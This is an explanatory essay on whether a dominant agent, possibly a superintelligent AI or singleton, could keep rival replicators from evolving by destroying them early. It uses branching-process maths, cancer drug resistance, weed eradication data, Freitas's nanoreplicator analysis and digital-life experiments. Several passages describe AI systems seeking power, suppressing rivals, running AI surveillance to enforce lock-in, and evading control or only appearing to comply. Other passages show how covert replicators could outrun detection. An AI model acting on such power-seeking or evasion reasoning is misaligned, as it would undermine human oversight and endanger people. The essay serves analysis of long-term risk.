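# Whether a Dominant, Stable Agent Could Keep Rival Replicators from Evolving by Destroying Them Early

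## The claim and where it comes from

Some writers on the long-term future hold that an agent far stronger than everyone else, with goals that never changed, could stop its competitors from evolving. The agent would find each new self-copying rival while it was still small and destroy it before it could spread or adapt. On this view, a powerful enough agent can shut down natural selection, which has run on Earth for as long as there has been life.

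The dominant agent in these discussions may be a world government, an alliance or an intelligent machine. The rivals may be anything that multiplies, from microbes and computer programs to breakaway colonies in space. Many people think the idea is wrong. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes Perry Metzger, who compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to trying to get rid of gravitation. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in Palladium magazine, denies that a single agent could define the entire future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere of influence.

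A third camp thinks control might work, but only if it is complete. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about evolving AI systems. They are responding to a critic who agrees with them about the threat but thinks it is further off. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute with ties to the group, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

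### Replicators and natural selection

A replicator is anything with copies that resemble it, such as a gene, a cell, a computer program or a machine that builds more machines like itself. The biologist Richard Dawkins defines the term about that broadly. The philosopher David Hull's slightly stricter definition requires a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact through successive rounds of copying.

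Evolution by natural selection requires more than copying. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* traces how later authors refined them. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must inherit those differences (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differing success). Darwin used the example of a wolf population. Long-legged wolves catch more prey, so they raise more cubs, which inherit their long legs. After enough generations, most wolves have long legs. The conditions are not limited to living things, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to technologies, including AI systems.

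A recent experiment shows that replicators can copy themselves and vary without passing on their variations. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used a 1,791-byte program as a genome. Running the program trains a small language model, a system that predicts text, to recite the program. The recital becomes the genome of the next generation, and any error in it is a mutation. Hintze followed one line for three generations and drew 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were perfect copies, and every error among the rest broke the program, so no variant survived to reproduce. Hintze then padded the genome with comments, which computers ignore. An error in a comment changed "ever" to "evs.", the mutant survived, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

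The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy its own file. Hintze points out that because these copies are exact, the lineage cannot evolve. It can still multiply, so a rival could threaten a dominant agent either by improving through selection or by filling the available space without changing. Only the first threat depends on Lewontin's conditions.

The three conditions are slightly imprecise. Philosophers have found populations that meet all three but don't change, because selection holds them at an equilibrium. They have also found populations that change without meeting all three. For example, if two variants leave the same average number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population changes, so a rival can win just by reproducing faster.

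The equation named after the geneticist George Price puts an amount on all this. When offspring inherit a trait faithfully, it reads

Δz = Cov(w, z)

where z is the trait, Δz is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is relative reproductive success, an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose half a population carries a gene that yields 3 percent more offspring. Score carriers 1 and the rest 0, and the covariance comes to about 0.0074, so the carriers' share goes from 50 percent to about 50.7. If everyone is nearly identical the covariance is close to zero, and so is the change.

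Yudkowsky used this equation against Metzger, who had argued that limited resources and several competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure they would produce. He argued that evolution can build something complicated only if variation is substantial, the link between trait and success persists, inheritance stays accurate over long periods, and a large part of the population is replaced often, with all these conditions holding over many rounds of selection. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread.

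His contrasting case is a tiny machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a mutant that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds. The mutant line would need about a hundred million doublings to double its numbers relative to the ordinary line, but machines that double every 1,000 seconds would use up every atom in the visible universe in fewer than 300 doublings.

This is a good answer to Metzger, but a commenter under the essay noticed that it overlooks dangerous variants that need little evolution. If self-copying machines have a circuit that shuts off their copying at some point, and one machine's offspring lack a working circuit, those offspring multiply without limit. This takes a single step of selection and no complex adaptation. A dominant agent that wants to stay dominant therefore has to prevent every dangerous variant, which is harder than preventing a long course of evolution.

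### What a singleton is

The agent in this claim is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

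The concept is much wider than "world government". A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, provided it coordinates the whole society's behaviour. People inside a singleton can pursue conflicting aims, as citizens of a liberal state do. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

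Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His reasons are the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies, and the chance that one agency gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to keep others from catching up. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* goes further and describes a scenario in which the leader can "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects". *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes and disputes that passage, on the ground that none of the arguments for a single winner makes the outcome certain.

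Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to prevent threats, so anyone who starts with "suppose there is a singleton" has already assumed most of what the claim is supposed to establish. "Dominant agent" is the safer term for something that is merely stronger than every rival at the start, because it leaves open whether that strength gives the agent a lasting ability to prevent threats.

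### Bostrom's argument

The link between singletons and evolution comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The paper argues against the belief that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will keep producing things worth having.

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine uploads, human minds running on computers. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and its copies need no childhood, so the population could double in days or less. No economy could keep pace, because even colonists spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Bostrom sketches two ways the resulting fierce competition could go wrong. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because those that refuse are less efficient, until no conscious mind remains. In the other,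 consciousness survives, but only in agents that do nothing except work. He calls the agents that lose out in both stories "eudaemonic", meaning that they stay conscious and do some things for their own sake.

Bostrom asks what anyone could do if either outcome turned out to be the default, and he finds only two possible remedies. He does not predict that either will happen.

One is to prevent the unwanted variants from arising. Bostrom grants that advanced technology could make copying errors negligible, but errors are only one source of novelty. Uploads that swap modules may produce unforeseen combinations. New mental capacities may interact in unpredictable ways, and ordinary growth or a newly learned idea can turn a harmless individual into a ruthless competitor. Stopping all of this might require a static society with no experiment or reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in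 itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves many times over and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way for them to disappear from the population. He calls prevention a "non-starter" as a strategy on its own, though it may help a little, for instance through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

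The other remedy is to change which variants succeed. In biology, the fitness function relates an individual's traits to its number of descendants. Bostrom observes that institutions, laws and other people's attitudes already shape this function, and a society could arrange them to favor eudaemonic agents over their competitors. He prefers mild measures, such as taxes and subsidies, to destruction, and he does not want to eliminate every other kind of agent, since many would be harmless and some useful.

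Early eradication is an extreme form of this second remedy. It lets rivals arise and then reduces their reproductive success to zero. The agent doesn't have to foresee every variant, which would be impossible, but it does have to catch every one. Bostrom's singleton has an easier task, because it can tolerate novelty while keeping the ability to intervene later if something turns malignant. The claim about early destruction applies to cases where later intervention would come too late.

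Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could carry out the second remedy. A local power might shape evolution inside its own borders, but doing so makes it somewhat less productive. Rival powers that put productivity first would then outgrow it, and selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. With fast-copying uploads, this might not take long. The restrained powers might even foresee defeat and abandon their policy before anyone forced them to. A singleton has no outside competitors that could outgrow it, but Bostrom adds that it must regulate its own affairs well enough that no internal challenge can topple it.

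The weak step in the argument is from "outgrown" to "eliminated". Bostrom himself distinguishes running out of resources altogether from holding an ever smaller share of a growing total. Which of the two happens to a self-restrained power depends on how well it can defend what it has. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, raises the possibility, when discussing alien civilisations, that nobody can threaten territory that someone else already occupies. Each territory could then keep its own rules indefinitely. If the same held between powers originating on Earth, a local power could control evolution in its own territory without controlling it elsewhere. Bostrom's "only" is convincing if the goal is to control evolution everywhere, but less so if the goal is to control it in one region.

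Bostrom also argues that only a singleton could control evolution. Even if he is right, a singleton might not be able to, and he spends far less time on whether it could.

### Why an agent would want to suppress rivals

Bostrom's singleton has a humane motive, the protection of lives worth living, but the claim doesn't depend on one. Philosophers of AI use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. *The Selfish Machine* argues that self-preservation, power and resources are useful for so many purposes that advanced AI systems may come to seek them even without being shaped by natural selection.

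Suppressing evolution looks like another intermediate goal of this kind. An agent that wants to protect a forest and one that wants to prove theorems both need matter and energy, and both stand to lose if something with other aims starts replicating. Destroying it takes few resources while it is small, and more the longer they wait. The same reasoning applies to an agent's own descendants. If copying without errors takes 0.001 percent of its resources, and mutant descendants would waste more than that on things it does not want, then the agent should copy without errors. It also has little to gain from letting its descendants evolve, because it can presumably design improvements faster than random mutation finds them.

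Some who argue this way conclude that the only serious competitors there will ever be are those that exist before the first agent becomes able to stop new ones. Several powerful agents might reach that point together and then bargain or fight, but they would not grow into an evolving population.

Imitative agents and loners alike seem to have a motive to destroy rivals only so far as those rivals threaten them. An agent with modest aims may not care who uses the rest of the universe. Others may find some replicators worth keeping, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately run evolutionary processes inside itself to increase its internal diversity. Accurate copying also preserves an agent's code, but doesn't guarantee that its goals survive a change in how well it reasons. The argument mostly establishes that a dominant agent has a reason to try to stop rivals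 from evolving.

### What would have to be true

For the attempt to succeed, seven things have to hold together.

1. Rivals start weak. An alien civilisation might already be as strong as the dominant agent at first contact, and then there is no early stage at which to strike.
2. The agent finds each rival in time. Rivals may come to hide, and punishment can encourage it. In a mathematical model of humans and AI systems evolving together, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour systems that evade control or merely appear to comply.
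3. The agent's goals stay fixed. An agent that slowly comes to want something else may stop suppressing rivals, or start favouring some of them.
4. Its own parts stay loyal. A large agent will consist of many copies, departments or machines, and any of these could begin to spread at the expense of the whole, a problem that Eugen Leitl and Yudkowsky were already debating in 1998.
5. Its reach covers every place where a rival could grow. One unwatched refuge gives a rival time to become strong.
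6. It can bear the cost. Watching and striking use resources, and they must not weaken the agent so much that it loses the dominance it is paying for.
7. All of this lasts as long as rivals can still appear.

Forethought offers the most detailed case that something like this combination is feasible. Its study assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and an unlimited supply of AI agents that reliably share its values. Forethought argues that such an institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person, though it would probably need far less surveillance than that. The institution would have to keep others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable power, or leaving for parts of space it does not control. Forethought considers the arguments about preserving information and fending off outsiders solid. It is less sure about the third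 and fourth conditions, giving AI systems the intended values and keeping those values from drifting.

Failure in any one of the first six can be enough to let a rival through, and the seventh increases the number of chances for such a failure. The hazard, or the chance of at least one escape in a year, roughly equals the number of new rivals per year (the supply rate) times the chance that a given rival escapes destruction (the miss probability), as long as that product is small. If 1,000 rivals appear each year and the agent misses one in a million, the hazard is one in a thousand. If the hazard stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the agent has a 90 percent chance of preventing any escape for a century, a 37 percent chance for a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 for ten thousand years.

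Claiming that an agent could last for a very long time is therefore different from claiming that it could last for ever. An agent can last for any finite period by making the hazard small enough. To have any real probability of lasting for ever, it must keep reducing the hazard fast enough that the sum over all future years stays finite. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once formed. A Forethought paper claims stability for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though an encounter with aliens, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe could end it.

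## Why a new rival is easiest to destroy at the start

The miss probability depends heavily on how large a rival has grown when the dominant agent attacks it. A lineage with only a few copies may die out by chance before anyone attacks. It also still needs time to become dangerous, and it has had few chances to produce a variant that the attack cannot kill. The dominant agent loses all three advantages as the lineage grows, but at very different lineage sizes.

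### Chance extinction

Mathematicians model the early life of a lineage as a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a random number of offspring, and each offspring does the same. Suppose the average is 1.5 offspring and the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Although the population grows by half each generation on average, 22 percent of founders leave no offspring, and their lineages end there.

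Let q be the probability that a founder's lineage eventually dies out. If the founder has k offspring, all k of their lineages must die out too, which happens with probability q^k. Averaging over every possible k gives

q = f(q), where f(q) = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

and p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of having no offspring, one, two and so on. For Poisson offspring with mean m, f(q) equals e^(−m(1−q)). The value q = 1 always solves the equation, but the extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With m = 1.5 that is about 0.42.

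Most of this extinction happens in the first few generations. Applying f repeatedly, starting from zero, shows that the lineage has a 22 percent chance of having died out after one generation, 31 percent after two and 36 percent after three. By then the surviving lineages usually have enough members that bad luck rarely hits them all. If each of ten copies has a chance of about 0.42 of its line dying out, the chance that all ten lines die out is that number to the tenth power, or about one in 6,300.

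An even simpler model assumes that copies divide and die at constant rates. If the birth rate b exceeds the death rate d, one copy's line dies out with probability d/b, and the lines of n copies all die out with probability (d/b)^n. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) uses this model for tumours. Its typical melanoma cell divides about once a week, a rate of 0.14 per day, and dies at a rate of 0.13 per day. The line of one such cell has a 93 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all lines die out is 48 percent for ten cells and about 0.06 percent for a hundred.

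Chance helps the dominant agent only against rivals that often fail by themselves, as cancer cells do. If a well-made machine copies itself a hundred times, on average, for every time it breaks down, a population starting from just one machine has only a 1 percent chance of dying out by itself.

If the agent destroys copies at an additional rate k, the extinction probability for one copy rises to (d + k)/b, and once d + k reaches b, extinction is certain from any starting size. For the melanoma cells, an extra death rate of 0.01 per day is enough. In the Poisson case, the agent must destroy a fraction 1 − 1/m of the offspring before they reproduce, which is one third when the mean m is 1.5 and nine tenths when it is 10. Conservationists work by the same rule. *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout 2002), the proceedings of a conference on invasive species, opens with a list of conditions for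 eradicating a population, including "removing them faster than they reproduce", putting every member of the population at risk, and preventing new arrivals.

Even when extinction is certain, it can take a long time. Bozic and colleagues measured 68 melanoma growths in patients taking the drug vemurafenib and found that they shrank at a median rate of 3 percent a day. At that rate, a growth of 1,000 cells takes about 230 days to fall to a single cell, and a growth of a billion cells takes about 690 days. Extinction is mathematically certain only if the killing continues at the same rate and the cells do not change in the meantime.

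### The time available

A lineage that grows from 1,000 copies to a billion has multiplied a million times, which takes about 20 doublings. If the agent first notices a rival at size D and can no longer destroy it at size E, the time in between is

W = T × log₂(E/D)

where T is the doubling time. Confirming the sighting, deciding what to do, reaching the place and doing the killing must together take less than W.

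Melanoma cells that grow by a net 1 percent a day double in 69 days, so 20 doublings take almost four years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes complete 20 doublings in less than seven hours, and a machine that doubled every 100 seconds would do so in 33 minutes.

Because the window depends on the logarithm of the rival's size at detection, noticing the rival at a tenth of the size adds only 3.3 doublings. That is 230 days for the tumour but five and a half minutes for the machine that doubles every 100 seconds. Responding an hour sooner gains an hour against any rival. An agent facing slow rivals can wait until it finds one to work out what to do, but against fast rivals it needs weapons in place and permission to use them before it detects anything.

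The formula assumes steady exponential growth, which is the worst case. Growth slows when rivals run short of materials or can spread only from the edge of the area they occupy. An agent that plans for 20 uninterrupted doublings will usually have more time than it expects, though a slow-growing rival may be harder to notice.

### Few chances to adapt

Each copying carries some small chance u of producing a variant that can survive the agent's attack. After N copyings, the chance that at least one such variant has appeared is

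P = 1 − e^(−uN)

If resistance arises by mutation once in every hundred million copyings on average, the chance that at least one resistant copy has appeared is 0.1 percent after 100,000 copyings, 63 percent after a hundred million, and 99.995 percent after a billion. In general, the chance becomes large as the number of copyings approaches one divided by the mutation rate. Well below that number, the rival probably has no resistance, but well above it the agent should assume that some copies are already resistant.

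Cancer researchers worked out much of this theory to explain why drugs fail. In *Evolution of resistance during clonal expansion*, Iwasa, Nowak and Michor (2006) model a tumour growing from one drug-sensitive cell until doctors detect it. They show that the probability of resistance rises with the tumour's size times the mutation rate. It is also higher if many cells die along the way, because the tumour then needs more divisions to reach a given size, and each division is another chance for a mutation.

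*A numerical approach for a discrete Markov model for progressing drug resistance* illustrates the size of this effect. For a tumour of 10,000 cells and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the formula above gives 9.5 percent if N is the number of cells. Allowing for cell death raises this to between 10.6 and 19.5 percent, depending on the death rates.

Some of these extra mutants don't last. In the melanoma example, a tumour goes through about 14 divisions for every cell it ends up with, but only one resistant cell in 14 starts a lasting line. These two effects cancel, so in the model of Bozic and colleagues, the chance that a lasting resistant line arose before treatment is again 1 − e^(−uN), where N is the number of living cells.

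Bozic and colleagues conclude that a single drug would fail in all 22 of the patients whose tumours they modelled, because the tumours were detected too late. About 50 different mutations can make a tumour resistant to a typical targeted drug, and each arises about once in a billion cell divisions, so u is about 5 in a hundred million. The smallest growth that doctors could detect had about 63 million cells, and at that size the chance of a lasting resistant line is already 96 percent. Treating tumours while they are tiny would solve the problem, but doctors rarely see them that early.

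Drug resistance in leukaemia is also less common when treatment starts early. Abbott and Michor (2006), in *Mathematical models of targeted cancer therapy*, report how often patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia develop detectable resistance to the drug imatinib within two years of starting it. The rate is 12 percent for patients who start early in the chronic phase, 32 percent for those who start late in it, and 62 percent for those who start in the accelerated phase that follows. The phases differ in more than the number of cancer cells, so that number may not explain the whole increase.

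An agent that misses the early stage can still attack in several ways at once. If a rival needs a separate mutation to survive each of two weapons, copies that resist both are far rarer, because their expected number depends on the square of the mutation rate. In the 22 patients, the calculated chance that a pair of drugs fails ranges from 0.1 percent for the smallest total tumour load to 28 percent for the largest. But if even one possible mutation defeats both drugs, the chance of failure is 68 percent for the smallest load and close to 100 percent for most patients. The agent therefore needs weapons different enough that no single mutation protects against them all. It also has to use them at the same time, since Bozic and colleagues found that giving the drugs one after the other works much less well.

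### Rescue during the attack

Resistance can also appear after the attack has begun. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a declining population adapts quickly enough to avoid extinction. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, model a population of N individuals that suddenly starts to shrink by a fraction r each generation. Rescue can come from resistant individuals that were present from the start, a fraction p of the population, or from new mutations during the decline. There will be about uN/r new mutants before the population disappears, so the chance of rescue is

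P = 1 − e^(−π(pN + uN/r))

where π is the chance that a single resistant individual founds a lasting line. Even useful mutations often disappear by chance while they are rare. A resistant line that grows by 1 percent per generation lasts only about 2 percent of the time.

The formula implies that the agent has reason to kill quickly as well as early, because a weak attack leaves more copies alive for longer, and each of them can mutate. Suppose u is again one in a hundred million, no copies are resistant at the start, and a resistant copy has a 10 percent chance of founding a lasting line. If the attack halves the rival every generation, a population of 100,000 has a 0.02 percent chance of rescue and a population of a billion has an 86 percent chance. If the attack removes only 1 percent per generation, the smaller population's chance rises to 1 percent and the larger one is almost certain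 to survive.

Killing a rival faster does not remove copies that are already resistant. Orr and Unckless show that these copies are more likely than new mutations to save the rival population when their initial frequency, p, is greater than u/r, where u is the rate of mutation to resistance and r is the rate at which the non-resistant population declines. A harsher attack raises r, which makes this condition easier to meet. The agent can deal with resistant copies only by attacking while the rival population is smaller or by adding a second, different weapon.

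Experiments support the main prediction. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that larger populations of this common bacterium survived an otherwise lethal antibiotic more often. So did populations that the researchers had made more diverse without making them larger.

Tanaka and Wahl (2022) find in *Surviving environmental change* that very small populations can be safer from extinction than medium-sized ones, but the effect takes too long to protect a new rival. In a small population, chance can spread a slightly harmful variant to every member, and that variant may happen to be the one that survives the new conditions. This takes on the order of one over the mutation rate in generations, far longer than a new rival has been small. The result does point to a real danger, though. A small population is usually uniform, so if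 the founder was resistant, all its descendants are too.

The table below compares the three advantages. It assumes an average of 1.5 offspring, a point of no return at a billion copies, a mutation rate of one in a hundred million, and, for simplicity, one copying event per living copy.

| Copies when attacked | Chance of dying out unaided | Doublings left | Chance of a resistant variant |
|---|---|---|---|
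| 1 | 42% | 30 | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 0.016% | 27 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 20 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | almost none | 13 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | almost none | 7 | 10% |
| 1 billion | almost none | 0 | 99.995% |

Luck helps the agent only until the rival has a few dozen copies at most. The rival's lack of resistance matters more for most purposes, because it lasts until there are millions of copies. How long it lasts depends entirely on the mutation rate. A rival that makes exact copies, as in Hintze's example of a language model copying its own file, never becomes resistant through mutation.

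### What weeds show

Governments have often tried to wipe out newly arrived weeds, and some have kept good records. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's volume, M. Rejmánek and M. J. Pitcairn analyse 53 infestations of 18 species that the California Department of Food and Agriculture tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Crews sprayed, dug up or ploughed under the plants, then kept returning until they had found none for three consecutive years.

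Eradication usually succeeded when the infestation covered less than a hectare. It succeeded for about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn think anyone with a realistic budget is very unlikely to eradicate a larger one.

Longer hours don't explain the successes. In every size class where crews had eradicated any infestations, they had spent more hours on average on those that remained than on those they had eradicated. This comparison is a little unfair, since infestations that are harder to eradicate take more hours. The success rates may also be too low, because 28 of the 53 campaigns were still going on and large infestations take longer to clear.

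In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) collected 136 campaigns against invasive insects, plants, fungi, bacteria and viruses, 66 of which succeeded. They tested four factors that experts often mention: how quickly the campaign began, how far the infestation had spread, how much people knew about the species, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a statistically significant effect.

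This is consistent with the mathematics. A six-month delay matters little if a species takes years to double, but a species that doubles every week can grow enormously in that time. The length of the delay alone should therefore predict little, because the outcome depends on how large the population is when someone acts. Still, the study covered 75 species but only 136 campaigns, so it could have missed a modest effect of delay.

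Neither study shows that small infestations were easier to eradicate because of chance extinction or lack of resistance. Crews had to find every plant, and larger infestations gave them more ground to search. Many weeds also leave seeds in the soil that sprout years later. A small rival is easier to destroy than a large one, but it may still be hard to destroy. Only four of 30 projects in the Galápagos against plants with limited distributions succeeded, according to a review cited by Pluess and colleagues.

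The largest rival an agent can destroy can also grow as the agent's methods improve. When *Turning the Tide* appeared, New Zealand conservationists were clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the islands they had first cleared about 40 years earlier. Better techniques made this possible. A dominant agent that keeps improving its methods could likewise attack a rival later and still destroy it.

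### Freitas on runaway nanomachines

The most detailed study of early eradication against an artificial replicator is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). It considers hypothetical microscopic robots that eat living things and turn them into more robots. Freitas calls the destruction of the biosphere by such robots "ecophagy".

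He estimates that the simplest robot able to do this would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. In principle, one robot's descendants could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours. But spreading would slow them down, since robots drifting on the wind from a single starting point would need about a month to cover the planet.

Freitas mainly argues that robots that multiplied quickly would give off enough heat to be easy to detect. Building a kilogram of these robots would take about 100 megajoules of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer, so the faster the robots multiply, the hotter the planet gets. If they multiplied too fast, their food would boil or burn. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas takes as roughly the level that climate scientists would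 notice at once, the robots would need about 20 months to finish. Slow robots would leave plenty of time to respond. Robots slow enough to escape thermal monitoring altogether would take many years, and defenders could still find them by taking samples.

Peter McCluskey pointed out a gap in this argument. Robots don't have to digest a forest to kill it. They could turn a tenth of it into new robots and cut up and store the rest, producing most of the heat only later. He estimates that destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit suggests, which would shorten the time needed from 20 months to two.

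Heat may also be a problem for defenders. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Homework* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that attackers would not mind heating their surroundings, while defenders might set a leaf on fire in trying to save it. A respondent said that nearly all such energy estimates were premature. Freitas argues that disabling a robot should take much less energy than building one. That is plausible for a single robot, but Yudkowsky was concerned with defending something delicate at close quarters, where even a little heat can do damage.

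Airborne robots would give far less warning. They would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, and copy themselves in about 46 minutes. After 1.85 days they would block 1 percent of the sunlight, about the smallest dimming that instruments of the time could detect. Three and a half hours later they would block nearly all of it. Freitas proposes clearing the air with a fleet of defensive robots carrying fine nets. The fleet would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once.

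That is far longer than the warning. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the robots at a hundred-millionth of their full mass. According to the window formula, this million-fold improvement would extend the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14, so the robots would still darken the sky before the first sweep ended. Freitas notes that the robots stop multiplying exponentially once they shade one another, which would let the defenders catch up. He also thinks that a net with 10,000 times as much material could complete the sweep in about 15 minutes. In either case, the defenders need to have built their fleet beforehand.

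Freitas assumes that the defender has prepared in advance, and he argues that this defender has three advantages over robots that are still multiplying. It can have huge numbers of defensive robots ready, it can devote all of them to fighting while the attackers must also copy themselves, and it only has to break complicated machines, which is easier than building them. He says that if destroying an attacker takes a tenth of the time an attacker needs to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the attackers' mass can keep the attackers' numbers from growing.

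Much of this changes if the attackers multiply in secret and then stop copying in order to destroy. At that stage, only preparation remains fully effective. Freitas calculates that about 40 grams of robots attacking a human body from inside could kill a person in one second, while a single milligram would need about 60 years. This difference shows the value of striking early, before the robots have multiplied.

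His 20-month figure is less useful as a general guide because it depends on the energy cost of a particular kind of chemistry, and he mentions that much more efficient methods may be possible in theory. It also applies only to rivals that build themselves out of raw materials. A program spreading across existing computers doesn't have to build anything, so the heat of construction would not reveal it.

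### Rivals that skip the early stage

All these calculations start from a small, new lineage that changes at random. Some rivals are not like that.

A rival may already be large when it becomes a rival. A colony that declares independence has its population and factories from the first day. Many small rivals that start at once would also be hard to destroy early. Freitas calculates that his wind-borne robots would take a month to cover the Earth if released from one place, but only 40 minutes if released from a million evenly spaced sites. The agent would have to reach all of these small groups almost simultaneously.

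A rival may also be resistant from the beginning. Its builders may have designed it to withstand the agent's weapons, or it may descend from survivors of an earlier attack, since attacks select for resistance. Even a single copy would then be resistant, and the rival's small size would only give the agent more time to find a different weapon.

Most seriously, a rival may be able to redesign itself. The formula 1 − e^(−uN) applies when resistance arises by chance, with the same probability at each copying. An intelligent rival can study the attack, work out a defence and test it in simulation without making any copies. How soon it becomes resistant then depends on its skill, time and information, and hardly at all on its numbers. Combining weapons also protects the agent less, because a designer can deliberately make two changes that random mutation would rarely produce in the same copy.

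Striking early helps because a small rival probably has less computing power, fewer materials and less room for experiments than a large one. Surprise also helps, and a dominant agent could keep some weapons secret and unused to preserve it. But it has to use them eventually, and any rival that survives the attack or watches from a distance can learn from it.

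## Where new rivals come from and how eradication shapes them

A dominant agent that faces ten times as many new rivals must cut its miss probability to a tenth just to keep the same hazard. The supply rate, the number of new rival lineages per year, is the product of two numbers:

supply rate = trials per year × chance that a trial produces a replicator

A trial is any event that could start a lineage, such as a random change to a program or an engineer's attempt to build a self-copying machine. Nobody can measure how many trials will occur in the distant future or how likely each one is to start a lineage. Researchers have measured that likelihood in small artificial worlds, though, and it can be far higher than they expected.

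### Replicators that nobody designed

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes a simulated computer called Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself, and put one copy into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, where its descendants competed for space and processor time. Tierra introduced copying errors by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, roughly in order of age and number of errors.

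Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One flipped bit at instruction 42 makes a program treat its middle as its end, so its offspring have only 45 instructions and lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so they use a neighbour's routine. According to Ray, whose laptop executed 12 million instructions an hour, parasites typically emerge within the first few million instructions of a run.

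Resistant hosts of 79 instructions then evolved and dominated some runs for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Ray tested 15 parasites of that size, and only one could live alongside the resistant hosts. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. Every replicator except the one Ray designed came from errors.

The reaper deleted individual programs throughout to make room. It did not target whole lineages, so it limited the population's size without limiting evolution.

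Ray's world started with a replicator. Later researchers used a similar system, Avida, to find out how often one arises by chance. A typical hand-written Avida replicator has 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million random programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports a search of one billion random programs of that length, which found 58 replicators, all different. Replicators were therefore about a hundred trillion times more common than they would be if the hand-written one were the only one. A dominant agent could similarly underestimate how often new rivals arise if it counted only the kinds it already knew.

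In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion, and found 914 that could replicate. Almost three quarters of these belong to four large clusters, in which changing a single instruction often turns one replicator into another. Nearly all of the 914 could evolve to reproduce faster, but only one of the two main families evolved the ability to do calculations, which Avida rewards with extra processor time. New replicators in the same world can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they might become.

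Replicators can also arise from programs that alter one another. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a very simple language called BFF. In each round they paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the researchers set them no goal. Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation.

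When the researchers added a single hand-written replicator to a fresh soup, replicators took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time. Like many new lineages, the added replicator could die out early through bad luck, because other programs could overwrite it before it had many copies.

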